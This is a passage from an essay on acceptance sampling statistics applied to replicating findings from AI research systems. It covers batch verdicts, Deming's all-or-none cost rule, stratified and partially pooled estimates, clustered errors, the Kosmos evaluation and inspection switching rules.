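The verdict is now useful to someone who wants to rely on an unchecked finding. A finding from an accepted batch is less than half as likely to be wrong as one from a rejected batch. If all batches had the same error rate, with the plan and average rate unchanged, both would have a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

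Real batches are unlikely to come in exactly two qualities. Göb and colleagues describe the possible rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 100 percent with two parameters, a and b. The average rate is a / (a + b), and the curve gets narrower as a + b increases. If a laboratory finds y defects among n findings, it updates the parameters to a + y and b + n − y, so the defect rate it should expect in the remainder is:

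(a + y) / (a + b + n)

The sum a + b therefore acts like a number of earlier replications that the laboratory adds to the new ones. The larger it is compared with n, the less the sample changes what the laboratory already believed.

The table below applies the formula to batches that average 10 percent defects. The first column gives the standard deviation of the defect rate across batches, and the last three give the expected defect rate among the unchecked findings after 60 replications.

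| Spread between batches | a + b | No defects found | 6 defects found | 12 defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 point | 899 | 9.4% | 10% | 10.6% |
| 2 points | 224 | 7.9% | 10% | 12.1% |
| 5 points | 35 | 3.7% | 10% | 16.3% |

With a spread of one point, even a sample of 60 with no defects lowers the expected defect rate by only about half a point, and it would be hard to justify treating that batch differently from one whose sample had 12 defects. With a spread of five points, the two batches clearly deserve different treatment.

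A laboratory can estimate the spread in defect rates between batches from its own records, and Göb and colleagues recommend using accumulated samples where they exist. If every batch has a 10 percent defect rate, the number of defects in samples of 60 has a standard deviation of 2.3. A spread of five percentage points between batches raises this to 3.8, and a dozen batches would usually be enough to detect the difference. A spread of two points raises it only to 2.6, which would take more than a hundred batches to detect. A laboratory with a short record therefore often cannot tell whether its verdicts on individual batches reflect real differences between them.

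How the laboratory forms batches also matters. *Statistical Quality Control* notes that mixing the product thoroughly before dividing it into lots has the same effect as a stable process. If a laboratory pools a year of findings and assigns them to batches at random, it removes nearly all the real differences between batches. Grouping findings by data source or model version preserves those differences, so a sample can reveal them.

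### Rating the system instead

Mood's independence holds for a given value of p. When the laboratory does not know p, it can use the sample to update its estimate of p, and therefore of how many defects remain in the unchecked findings. If 12 of the first 60 findings from an unfamiliar system are defects, the laboratory can reasonably expect about a fifth of the other 340 to be defects too.

But it makes just as much sense to expect this of next month's batch, if the system stays the same, or of last month's batch, which nobody sampled. The inference depends on what the laboratory has learned about the system, not on which batch a finding belongs to.

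The main argument for rating the system instead of accepting or rejecting each batch is that, when the defect rate is constant, the unchecked findings in rejected batches are no worse on average than those in accepted ones. Suppose a laboratory replicates 60 findings a month for a year and the system's true defect rate is 10 percent throughout. If it judges each month's batch separately, it will probably accept about five and reject about seven by chance. If it pools the 720 replications and finds 72 defects, it can estimate the system's defect rate at 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 12 percent. A single month with six defects gives an interval of roughly 4 to 20 percent. Pooling assumes that the rate is the same for every topic and month, which the laboratory has to check.

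Uncertainty about the defect rate therefore justifies sentencing only for a short time. Suppose a new system has a defect rate of either 5 or 15 percent in every batch, and the laboratory considers both equally likely. If the rate is 5 percent, a typical first sample contains three defects and makes the lower rate about 20 times as likely as the higher one. After a second such sample, the odds are over 400 to one. If the laboratory then judges the third batch only by the 60 replications from that batch, it ignores the first two samples, which provide most of its evidence about the rate.

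When a supplier has a long and steady record, a new sample adds almost no information. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) considers a car-parts supplier that has delivered a million parts, three of them defective, in daily lots of 1,000. Without inspection, the next lot has a 99.6 percent chance of containing no defective parts. If an inspector checks 260 parts and finds them all good, the chance rises to 99.7 percent, and 510 good parts raise it to 99.8 percent. No AI research system has a comparable record, but the calculation shows how a good rating could eventually replace sampling.

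A laboratory that only wants to rate its AI system may not need batches. Barnett proves that the number of defects in a sample has the same probability distribution whether the sample is drawn from a lot or directly from the process, so an inspector who only wants to monitor the process's defect rate, p, gains nothing by forming lots first. For research, this could mean giving each new finding a 15 percent chance of replication as soon as the system reports it. The laboratory would still need a complete list of findings and a random selection that nobody could influence.

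### Deming's all-or-none rule

A rating still leaves open what to do with the findings. Deming answers with a comparison of two costs. Let k₁ be the cost of checking one item and k₂ the cost of letting a defect through. If the process is stable, the rule for the lowest average cost is:

- If p is less than k₁ / k₂, check nothing.
- If p is greater than k₁ / k₂, check everything.

One of his examples is a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought. About 1.5 in 10,000 were defective. A test cost 30 cents, and replacing a bad circuit later cost 100 times as much, so testing would have paid only if more than 1 percent of circuits were defective. By testing, the manufacturer was losing 29.6 cents per circuit, or almost $18 for a set with 60 circuits. In another example, checking a bank's transactions was worth the cost. A check cost 25 cents and correcting an undetected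 error cost $500, so checking paid if more than one transaction in 2,000 had an error, and the clerks made at least one error in 1,000.

The rule follows from Mood's theorem. Checking an item costs k₁, and leaving it unchecked costs p × k₂ on average. Since the sample does not change p for the remainder, whichever option is cheaper for the first item is also cheaper for the last. Checking only some items gives a total cost between that of checking all of them and that of checking none.

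Suppose that replicating a machine-learning result costs $2,000 and that 10 percent of a system's findings are false. The table compares three policies for a batch of 400 findings. The sampling plan is the same as before: replicate 60 findings, and replicate the whole batch if it fails.

| Harm from one false finding | Break-even rate | Check nothing | Check everything | Sampling plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
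| $10,000 | 20% | $400,000 | $800,000 | $650,000 |
| $50,000 | 4% | $2,000,000 | $800,000 | $1,250,000 |

Sampling is not the cheapest policy in either case. Deming describes a similar case in which assemblies cost $24 to test and $780 to replace later, and 2 percent were defective. That was below the break-even rate of 3.1 percent, so the cheapest policy was to check nothing. He calculated that following the military sampling standard would have doubled the total cost.

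A laboratory that can withhold findings but cannot replicate them all can apply the same rule using Hald's break-even rate, which replaces k₁ with the loss from withholding a finding. For example, if that rate is 5 percent and a system has a stable defect rate of 10 percent, the laboratory should withhold every batch from the system until its developers improve it.

Replication errors move the break-even rate without changing the all-or-none character of the rule. With a miss rate m, a false alarm rate f, and a loss L from wrongly discarding a sound finding, checking everything is cheaper if:

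p(1 − m)k₂ > k₁ + (1 − p)fL

In the $50,000 case, suppose both error rates are 10 percent and discarding a sound finding costs $5,000. The break-even rate then rises from 4 to about 5.5 percent. This assumes that errors in different replications are independent, which would not be true if the inspector consistently missed one kind of mistake.

### Where sampling is worth its cost

The all-or-none result applies to much more than Deming's factories, and to much more elaborate inspection plans than the one in the table. It requires that the items have independent and identical chances of being defective, and that the total cost be a sum of costs that arise separately for each item, but research can easily violate both conditions.

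The cost of testing several claims is not always the sum of what each would cost to test alone. For example, one new group of patients might be used to test ten claims about the same drug. The laboratory pays mainly for recruiting the group, so it might be cheapest to test those ten claims and leave more expensive ones untested. A journal's losses from false findings may not add up item by item either, if the first false finding does most of the damage to its reputation.

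The independence condition fails when p is unknown or batches differ, because one replication then carries information about other findings. Sampling can then save a lot of money. In the earlier example, batches have defect rates of 5 and 15 percent. With $2,000 per replication and $20,000 of harm from a false finding, the break-even rate is 10 percent. Checking nothing and checking everything both cost $800,000 per batch on average. The 60-replication plan, with full replication of rejected batches, costs about $660,000. If the laboratory knew each batch's true rate, it could check only the bad batches, at an average cost of $600,000. The sample achieves about 70 percent of that possible saving.

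How much this saves depends on the break-even rate. Deming points out that the cheapest policy is to check nothing if even the worst batch is below that rate, and to check everything if even the best batch is above it. In the example, if the break-even rate were 4 or 20 percent, the sample would not help decide what to do with a batch, even though the batches would differ just as much.

Even Deming, who wanted textbooks to stop teaching standard acceptance plans, recommends a sampling rule when quality swings unpredictably around the break-even rate. He calls this a "state of chaos", and says that samples and remainders are then somewhat correlated. The rule comes from Joyce Orsini's doctoral thesis:

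- If letting a defect through costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, check everything.
- If it costs between 10 and 1,000 times as much, check 200 items, accept the remainder if none is defective, and otherwise check the remainder too.
- If it costs less than 10 times as much, check nothing.

Orsini's rule suits factories with very few defects. A batch of research findings with a 5 percent defect rate would have practically no chance of producing 200 clean replications, so the middle option would nearly always mean checking everything. A plan with a higher acceptance number would suit research better.

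The all-or-none rule also requires numbers that are hard to obtain. In *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a thesis about a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, Puntel (1995) objects that a buyer has to inspect many parts to learn p before using the rule to decide whether to inspect any, and must then keep checking that p has not changed. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes "check nothing" literally, but Deming does not. He advises buyers never to be without information and says they need small routine samples in any case, which in effect asks them to maintain a rating.

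Puntel also argues that Mood's theorem counts equally against control charts, the running plots of sample results that Deming prefers, because they rely on samples too. This seems wrong. A chart tracks the process, and a sample is still evidence about its process under the theorem. The theorem only rules out using a sample to predict the rest of its batch when the process rate is already known.

The cost of a missed defect, k₂, may be the weakest number in the rule. Puntel notes that one analyst can reach completely different results by counting slightly different costs, and may overestimate k₂ and end up inspecting everything. According to Baudin, damage to the company's reputation dominates this cost and is hard to quantify. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that the factory version also assumes that someone tests the final product and that a defective part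 always makes it fail. The manufacturer can then see what each defect costs. A false research finding may go unnoticed for years while other scientists build on it, or nobody may ever use it. A laboratory could try a range of values for k₂ to see whether the decision changes. In the machine-learning example with a 10 percent defect rate, it changes at a k₂ of $20,000.

Full inspection can also become permanent. Deming regarded it as a stage on the way to a process good enough to need no inspection. Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases and found that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it, but in several of these cases the process did not improve enough over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

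Another argument for sentencing batches is that rejections put pressure on the producer. Puntel considers this indirect effect probably much more important than the direct effect on quality. It works even when the verdict on a batch gives no information about its unchecked findings, because a worse system still has more of its batches rejected, and its developer would notice. But a published rating based on the same replications would put similar pressure on the developer, without requiring anyone to withhold one batch and release another of the same quality.

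## When error rates differ between topics

A system's rating is an average over everything it worked on, and few systems are equally reliable on every subject. An AI system might make few mistakes when comparing machine-learning methods but many when interpreting patient records. This unevenness does not bias the average, because random sampling from a closed list works however mixed the list is. It also does not change the probability that the batch passes.

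The average becomes misleading when someone uses it for anything other than describing that one batch.

### One average for ten topics

Suppose a system reports 10,000 findings, 1,000 in each of ten topics. The share of false findings is 3 percent in nine of the topics and 40 percent in the tenth, drug safety. The batch then contains 670 false findings, a defect rate of 6.7 percent, and the plan with 60 replications and an acceptance number of five passes such a batch about 79 percent of the time.

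For the batch as a whole this is defensible, since 6.7 percent is not far above the acceptable rate of 5 percent. But no single topic has a defect rate near 6.7 percent. Drug safety makes up a tenth of the batch and contains 60 percent of its false findings. A doctor who reads only the drug safety findings gets two false ones in every five, while someone who reads only the other topics gets fewer than half as many errors as the rating suggests.

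Sorting failures by topic may not reliably reveal this, because a sample of 60 contains only about six drug safety findings. Two or three of them will typically fail, but two failures out of six are compatible with a defect rate anywhere from 4 to 78 percent. Six successful replications in another topic are compatible with a rate as high as 46 percent. The laboratory could also blame the wrong topic. If it checks six findings in each, there is about an 11 percent chance that at least one of the nine good topics has two or more failures. Several failures in one topic are a good reason to draw more findings from it, but not enough to estimate its defect rate precisely.

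### Sampling each topic separately

In stratified sampling, the laboratory divides its list by topic and draws a set number of findings at random from each topic. Drawing six findings from each of the ten topics ensures that every topic is represented. It also makes the estimate of the overall rate slightly more precise, because the number of drug safety findings in the sample no longer varies by chance. In the example, the standard error falls from 3.2 to 2.9 percentage points, the same reduction that about 15 extra replications would give.

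The laboratory can also check more findings in topics where it expects more errors, as long as it weights the results by each group's share of the batch. Say it checks 30 drug safety findings, of which 12 fail, and 30 from the other nine topics, of which one fails. The raw failure rate is 13 out of 60, or 22 percent, which is far above the batch's error rate because drug safety makes up half the sample but only a tenth of the batch. The weighted estimate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 3.3%, or 7 percent.

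Judging each topic separately takes many more replications. The required sample size hardly depends on the number of findings, so a topic with 1,000 findings needs about as many replications as the whole batch of 10,000. Using the same plan ten times takes 600 replications. But a topic with 3 percent defects then passes 99 percent of the time, and the drug safety findings almost never pass.

Topics with very few findings need fewer replications. Wald's sequential test reduces the number even more here, because most of the topics are clearly good and the remaining one is clearly bad. By Wald's approximation, the test would take about 260 replications on average to judge all ten topics.

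Giving each topic its own verdict also creates more chances for a wrong one. If all ten topics had exactly the acceptable error rate of 5 percent, each would have a 7.9 percent chance of failing, and the chance that at least one would fail would be 56 percent. To keep that chance at 10 percent, the laboratory would have to limit the producer's risk for each topic to about 1 percent, which requires still larger samples. It probably makes sense to judge a topic separately only if there is reason to think its error rate is different.

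### Partial pooling

A laboratory with 60 replications across ten topics can give every topic the overall error rate of 6.7 percent (complete pooling) or rate each topic only on its own six findings (no pooling). Both options seem bad, and partial pooling is a compromise between them. It moves each topic's own result towards the average of all topics, and moves it further when the topic has fewer findings or the topics are more alike.

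Survey statisticians face the same problem when a large national survey has only a few respondents in each district, and they address it with methods called small area estimation. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) applies these methods to tests of AI systems, where the estimate for a topic is imprecise if evaluators have graded few answers on it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also recommends partial pooling for AI evaluations and argues that it gives more stable estimates than full pooling or no pooling, particularly when some groups have many more results than others.

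The formula that Göb and colleagues use for batches, (a + y) / (a + b + n), also estimates the defect rate in a topic. Here y is the number of defects among the n findings checked in that topic, and a / (a + b) is the average defect rate p across topics. The sum a + b equals p(1 − p)/σ² − 1, where σ is the standard deviation of the defect rate between topics. The next table shows the effect of σ when the average is 6.7 percent and the laboratory has checked six findings in a topic. The last column applies to a topic in which it has checked none.

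| Spread between topics (σ) | Estimate after 0 failures in 6 | Estimate after 2 failures in 6 | Chance that an unchecked topic exceeds 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6.5% | 7.7% | under 1% |
| 5 points | 5.4% | 12% | 7% |
| 11 points | 2.7% | 23% | 15% |

The ten topics in the example have a spread of 11 points. If two of six drug safety findings fail, partial pooling estimates that topic's error rate at 23 percent, which is much better than 6.7 percent but still far below the true 40 percent. Partial pooling improves the estimates for most topics by treating extreme results as partly luck, but its main weakness is that it understates the problem in a topic that really is extreme. More data would correct this. If 24 of 60 drug safety findings failed, the estimate would be 38 percent.

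For a topic nobody has sampled, the best estimate of the defect rate is 6.7 percent in every row, but that estimate is less reliable when the spread is larger. With a spread of two points, a scientist could reasonably use the overall rating for an unchecked topic. With a spread of 11 points, there is roughly a one in seven chance that the topic's defect rate is over 15 percent.

Even this assumes that the unchecked topic resembles the checked ones, as if the laboratory had chosen which topics to sample at random. If it skipped a topic because the findings were hard to replicate, they may also have been hard for the AI system to get right. The laboratory must also estimate the spread from the topics it sampled, and a handful of topics is too few to estimate it well. *MMLU*, a widely used test of AI models' knowledge, groups its questions into subjects and its subjects into four broad domains.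 *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) models the variation between subjects but treats the four domains as fixed, to avoid estimating a spread from only four of them.

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, tried a similar calculation on real data. They chose a and b from published results on other benchmarks, then predicted an AI system's results on a new benchmark, using at most 31 answers from it to update the prediction. In a competition, their squared error was 24.6 percent lower than if they had always predicted 50 percent. Anyone who knew the usual success rate could also have beaten that constant prediction, but the result still suggests that results on old topics carry some information about new ones.

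### The Kosmos evaluation

Error rates can also differ between kinds of work within one topic. The clearest published example is the evaluation of Kosmos, an automated research system from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective, and it runs many data-analysis and literature-search agents in parallel for up to 12 hours. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes reports in which every statement cites part of its own analysis or a publication.

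In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports they call "representative" and sorted them into data analysis, literature review and synthesis (interpretation that combines results). Scientists with relevant expertise then judged each statement as supported or refuted, without access to the code or papers behind it. They checked data-analysis statements by writing their own analysis of the same dataset, and literature statements by searching for publications themselves.

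The experts found 79.4 percent of the statements accurate. The paper's percentages for each type are consistent with the counts below. The intervals treat the statements as independent.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Percentage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 73% to 94% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 63% to 94% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 33% to 80% |
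| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 70% to 87% |

Withholding the code was a good choice, because an expert who follows the system's steps may repeat its mistakes. The instructions to the experts also describe the statements as a random sample from the report. But someone chose the three reports, so the figures describe those reports better than they describe Kosmos in general.

Some details of the method probably made the results look better. When an expert first answered "unsure" because a statement was badly worded or incomplete, the researchers clarified it or added information and asked again. A reader of the report would have had only the original wording. The experts also judged each synthesis statement only as an inference, assuming the results it rested on were correct. If those results are right 85.5 percent of the time, the inference is right 57.9 percent of the time, and the two kinds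 of error are independent, then both are right only about half the time.

The experts also used the original data, so they did not test any claim on new data. A correct analysis of a misleading dataset would therefore count as accurate. The 79.4 percent measures how well Kosmos handled the data and literature it had, and the share of its claims that would hold up in new data could be quite different.

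### When the mix of work changes

The overall figure depends on how many statements of each type the reports contained. In the sample, 54 percent were data analysis, 27 percent literature review and 19 percent synthesis. Someone who asks Kosmos for a more speculative report, with 30 percent analysis, 20 percent literature and 50 percent synthesis, should expect a different accuracy:

0.3 × 85.5% + 0.2 × 82.1% + 0.5 × 57.9% = 71%

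The share of inaccurate statements rises from 21 to 29 percent, although Kosmos is no worse at any of the three tasks. Conversely, a developer could raise the rating of an unchanged system by having it write more summaries of the literature and fewer interpretations. Two systems with the same overall rating may also differ a lot on the work a particular user needs.

Anyone can make this correction if the rating comes with separate results for each type of work. Edison Scientific's *FAQ* says only that experts agree with its agents' data analysis "above 75%" of the time, so a customer with an unusual kind of data can't adjust the figure for it.

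The corrected figure of 71 percent has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, compared with about 8 for the original 79.4 percent, because half of the new report is synthesis and the experts judged only 19 synthesis statements. Those 19 account for almost nine-tenths of the uncertainty in the corrected figure. If the evaluators had known that users wanted reports with this much synthesis, they could have drawn half of the 102 statements from synthesis and reduced the margin to about 8 points. A laboratory should therefore ask what people will use the system for before deciding how many findings of each type to check.

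Reweighting also assumes that accuracy within each type stays the same when the subject changes. This is hard to verify, as a small independent test shows. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) examined three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed in radiation biology. For each, it repeated the calculation with thousands of random genes or gene sets to see whether the ones Kosmos had picked did any better.

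- Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes before irradiation would show a stronger response from genes controlled by p53, which helps protect against cancer. The correlation was weak and in the wrong direction, and 76 percent of random gene sets gave one at least as strong.
- It named two genes, OGT and CDO1, as predictors of how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. OGT did no better than many random genes. CDO1 did better than all but 0.4 percent of them.
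- It proposed a set of 12 genes to predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. The set ranked patients better than about 98 percent of random sets did, but the size of its effect was not unusual.

Nusrat and Nusrat count this as one false result, one well-supported discovery (CDO1) and one uncertain result. "False" seems too strong for the p53 hypothesis, because the dataset had only four cell types. Even a perfect correlation across four points arises by chance about one time in twelve, so the test could hardly have confirmed the hypothesis either.

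One success in three is weak evidence that Kosmos's success rate in this field is below 79.4 percent. If each hypothesis had a 79.4 percent chance of success, three hypotheses would produce at most one success about 11 percent of the time. With the 57.9 percent rate for synthesis, which is probably the fairer comparison, this would happen 38 percent of the time. The two tests also used different standards, since Nusrat and Nusrat required a gene to perform better than random genes and the experts in the company's evaluation did not. Edison Scientific has since rebuilt the system and now calls the version used in both tests "Legacy Kosmos".

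### Findings that fail together

One of the statements the experts refuted claimed a strong correlation between two substances in mouse brains. The evaluator found that the system had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. Any other statement based on those values could also be wrong. According to Mitchener and colleagues, a typical Kosmos discovery contains about 25 claims that rest on the work of only eight or nine agents, so one bad analysis can make several claims wrong.

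Findings can share other causes of error, such as a biased dataset or a false belief from the literature. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes how several AI research systems could read the same one-sided literature and all support the same false hypothesis. Later systems may then cite the earlier ones as if they were independent evidence. In that case, related errors could extend across topics and developers.

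A simple random sample from a closed batch still gives a correct estimate for that batch. The estimate is less reliable when a laboratory uses cluster sampling, which means picking a few groups of related findings and checking many in each. A laboratory might do this because ten claims about one dataset take less work to test than ten claims about ten datasets. Checking one batch thoroughly and using the result to rate the system that produced it has the same problem if the batch contains only a few groups.

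If the laboratory in the ten-topic example picks three topics at random and checks 20 findings in each, it has a 70 percent chance of missing drug safety and finding a defect rate of about 3 percent. If drug safety is included, it finds about 15 percent. The true average is 6.7 percent. Checking 200 findings per topic would reduce the random variation around 3 or 15 percent, but it would not move either estimate closer to 6.7 percent.

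The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly defects gather in groups. Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, define it for this kind of sample as:

ρ = σ² / (p(1 − p))

Here p is the average defect rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rate between groups. If all groups have the same rate, ρ is 0. If every group is either entirely sound or entirely defective, ρ is 1. For the ten topics it is about 0.2. When the laboratory checks k findings in each group, the variance of its estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

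Design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of findings by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is how many independent findings would be equally informative. For 60 replications, it depends heavily on how many groups they come from:

| How the laboratory draws 60 findings | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 60 groups | 60 | 60 |
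| 5 from each of 12 groups | 43 | 33 |
| 10 from each of 6 groups | 32 | 21 |
| 20 from each of 3 groups | 21 | 13 |

To calculate the risks of an acceptance plan, the laboratory needs the whole distribution of the number of defects. The beta-binomial model supplies it in two steps. Each group first gets its own defect rate from a beta distribution with mean p, and each finding in the group then has that probability of being a defect. The probability of j defects among k findings from one group is:

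P(j) = C(k, j) × B(a + j, b + k − j) / B(a, b)

B is the beta function, a = p(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1). With an average defect rate of 5 percent and ρ at 0.2, about 68 percent of groups show no defects in 20 findings. If defects were independent, only 36 percent would. Because the average rate is the same in both cases, the remaining groups contain more defects each when defects are correlated.

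This weakens the plan with 60 replications and an acceptance number of five. If the findings come from three groups of 20 and ρ is 0.2, the producer's risk rises from 8 to 20 percent and the consumer's risk from 10 to 33 percent.

### Health records in Rwanda

Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, used the beta-binomial model to plan checks of health records in Rwanda. Each community health worker there visits 40 to 60 households and records details such as how many young children live in them. A supervisor can revisit some households and compare the answers with the register. Errors cluster by worker because a careless worker makes many of them.

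The researchers wanted to distinguish areas with 5 percent wrong records from areas with 25 percent, with both risks at most 10 percent. If errors were independent, 20 households would be enough. Their calculations for grouped errors gave these totals:

| Health workers sampled | Households needed, ρ = 0.1 | Households needed, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 136 | No sample is enough |
| 3 | 45 | No sample is enough |
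| 4 | 36 | 160 |
| 5 | 30 | 60 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |

If a supervisor visits one household from each of 20 workers, grouping has no effect on the sample. A supervisor who samples only two workers, with ρ at 0.1, would have to visit 68 households per worker, which is more than a worker has.

The design effect explains why some plans are impossible. As the number of households per worker grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds the number of workers divided by ρ. With three workers and ρ at 0.2, the effective sample size is at most 15 households, and the plan needs 20. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues express this limit as a minimum number of groups, equal to ρ times the sample size needed if items were independent. The plan with 60 replications therefore needs at least six groups if ρ is 0.1 and 12 if it is 0.2.

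Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues use α for the risk of passing a bad area and β for the risk of failing a good one. Industrial sampling usually reverses these symbols, with α for the producer's risk and β for the consumer's risk.

Checking few groups can still be the right choice when each new group is expensive. If reaching a worker costs $500 and each household costs $10, then 20 workers with one household each cost $10,200. Three workers with 15 households each need more than twice as many visits but cost only $1,950. Both plans meet the limits when ρ is 0.1. Research can involve a similar tradeoff, since getting access to another hospital's records may take months, while testing one more claim on them takes an afternoon.

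The laboratory must know ρ in advance, but a small study tends to underestimate it. In simulations with four workers and nine households each, the usual estimator gave average values of 0.04 and 0.065 when the true ρ was 0.1. Sampling more groups reduces the effect of such errors. When the researchers planned for a ρ of 0.1 and the true value was 0.2, sampling four workers with nine households each gave a consumer's risk of nearly 14 percent, while sampling nine workers with three households each gave just under 11 percent and required fewer visits.

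Hund and colleagues compared the beta-binomial model with two other methods and found that the exact shape of the distribution hardly matters. It matters more whether ρ or σ stays constant when the average rate changes, and neither did in data from vaccination surveys. A laboratory that measures ρ on a poor system should not assume that ρ will be the same for a good one.

### Three reports and 380 papers

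The Kosmos statements came from three reports. If each report supplied about 34 statements, a ρ of 0.1 would reduce the 102 statements to an effective sample of about 24, and a ρ of 0.2 would reduce it to about 13. The margin of error for the 79.4 percent would then be 16 or 22 percentage points instead of 8. Nobody has published ρ for Kosmos, and three reports are too few to measure it well. The 8-point margin is fair for the three reports themselves, but the evaluation rates Kosmos as a whole much less precisely than 102 independent statements would. Checking every remaining statement in those reports would not have improved that precision much. Checking three statements from each of 34 reports would have been far more informative for the same number of checks.

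A finance project shows how large a batch of closely related findings can look. In *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) searched company accounts for signals that predict stock returns. They started with over 30,000 candidates, kept the 95 that passed a series of statistical tests, and had a language model write complete papers about them. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, they produced four papers per signal, 380 in total, in about 12 hours.

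The four papers about each signal report the same result but explain it differently. Novy-Marx and Velikov asked the model for one explanation based on information spreading slowly among investors, one on companies' production, one on consumption, and one of its own choosing. If the signal does not predict returns in new data, the main result of all four papers is false. For that result, ρ within a group of four is 1, and the 380 papers contain at most 95 separate findings. A laboratory that drew 60 papers at random would test only about 47 different signals. It should instead draw from a list of the signals and check the explanations separately, since one explanation can be wrong while another is right.

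Even 95 is probably too high. *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2025), which reports an earlier version of the project, lists the accounting figures behind each signal. Of the 95 signals, 37 are the change in a company's common stock divided by another figure, such as total assets, sales or number of employees. Another 22 are the change in long-term debt issuance, divided in the same way. If changes in common stock stopped predicting returns, many of the 37 signals would probably fail together.

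In the extreme case, the signals within each of these two families are either all correct or all wrong, and the other 36 signals are independent. The effective number of findings is then 95² / (37² + 22² + 36), or about five. The true number is surely higher, because dividing by sales and dividing by debt do not give identical signals. But a laboratory rating this way of doing research would learn more from a few signals based on quite different data than from replicating all 95.

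## When the system changes over time

A rating holds only while the system stays the same, but developers often replace the model or rewrite the prompts. Manufacturers have the same problem when suppliers' machines wear out, and inspectors have developed several ways to detect and respond to changes.

### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

Under the rules of the Department of Defense, every producer starts on normal inspection. After that, the inspector adjusts the strictness to the results of recent batches:

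- If two batches fail within five or fewer in a row, the inspector moves to tightened inspection.
- If five batches in a row pass tightened inspection, the inspector goes back to normal.
- If ten batches in a row pass normal inspection with few enough defects in total, and production is steady, the inspector may move to reduced inspection, which uses smaller samples. A failed batch or irregular production ends it.
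- If five batches fail during a period of tightened inspection, sampling stops until the producer has corrected the cause.

ISO has similar rules but uses a score to decide when a producer has earned reduced inspection. For most plans, a batch adds three points to the score if it would have passed a slightly stricter limit, and resets the score to zero if not. The 2026 edition also lets inspectors skip randomly chosen batches if the producer and product have qualified.

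Tightened inspection often keeps the sample size and lowers the acceptance number. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the sample stays at 125 and the acceptance number falls from five to three. Making the same change to the plan with 60 replications gives these results:

| True defect rate | Passes normal inspection | Passes tightened inspection | Average batches until tightened inspection | Average batches until sampling stops |
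|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 65% | 58 | 125 |
| 8% | 65% | 28% | 6 | 13 |
| 15% | 10% | 1.5% | 2 | 7 |

The fourth column comes from the formula (2 − P⁴) / ((1 − P)(1 − P⁴)), where P is the probability that a batch passes normal inspection.

These rules separate good systems from bad ones well, but they are slow. If batches are monthly, a system with 15 percent defects continues for seven months before sampling stops. The 1963 version of the standard was slower still, because it stopped sampling only after ten batches in a row on tightened inspection. *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (Brown and Rutemiller, 1974) gives the average number of batches before sampling stopped under that version, for a plan with a sample of 80 and an acceptable defect rate of 1 percent. The average was 661 batches for a producer with 1 percent defects,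 25 for one with 2 percent, and 13 for one with 4 percent.

They also point out that any process with some defects will eventually have its sampling stopped by chance, even if its quality never changes. In the table above, a steady system with 5 percent defects that is moved to tightened inspection has a 55 percent chance of having its sampling stopped before it returns to normal inspection.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that both sides lose much of their protection if they use the published plans without the switching rules. In one of its examples, a scheme that alternates between samples of 50 and 80 separates good producers from bad ones as well as a single plan with 233 checks. But that result applies to a long series of batches with a constant defect rate. In the first batch after the rate changes, the inspector is still using the normal plan and can judge the batch only by that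 plan's sample.

A simpler scheme moves to tightened inspection after one batch fails and returns to normal after one passes. With the two plans in the table, the long-run chance of accepting a batch with 15 percent defects falls from 9.7 to 1.6 percent, with no extra replications, but the chance of rejecting a batch with 5 percent defects rises from 7.9 to 10.8 percent. For a laboratory with monthly batches, switching after one failure is probably better than waiting for a second.

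### Why isolated batches have their own standard

The normal plans in ISO 2859-1 are lenient because they rely on the switching rules to catch a bad producer in later batches. ISO has a separate standard, ISO 2859-2, for isolated batches and for series too short for the switching rules to work. Its plans start from the rejectable rate and usually keep the consumer's risk at that rate below 10 percent, so the protection for each batch comes from its own sample.

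AI research systems often fall into the second category. If a developer replaces a model after six months, a laboratory with monthly batches gets only six batches from it. Moving to reduced inspection requires ten good batches in a row, and even leaving tightened inspection requires five. A laboratory in this position should choose its plan as if each batch stood alone. The plan with 60 replications is suitable because it limits the consumer's risk at 15 percent defects without relying on switching rules.

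### Checking a continuous stream

Batches cause some delay themselves, because the laboratory has to wait for the list to close. In 1943 Dodge published a plan for items that come off a production line one after another. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

1. Check every item until i items in a row are sound.
2. Then check only a random fraction f of the items. At the first defect, go back to step 1.

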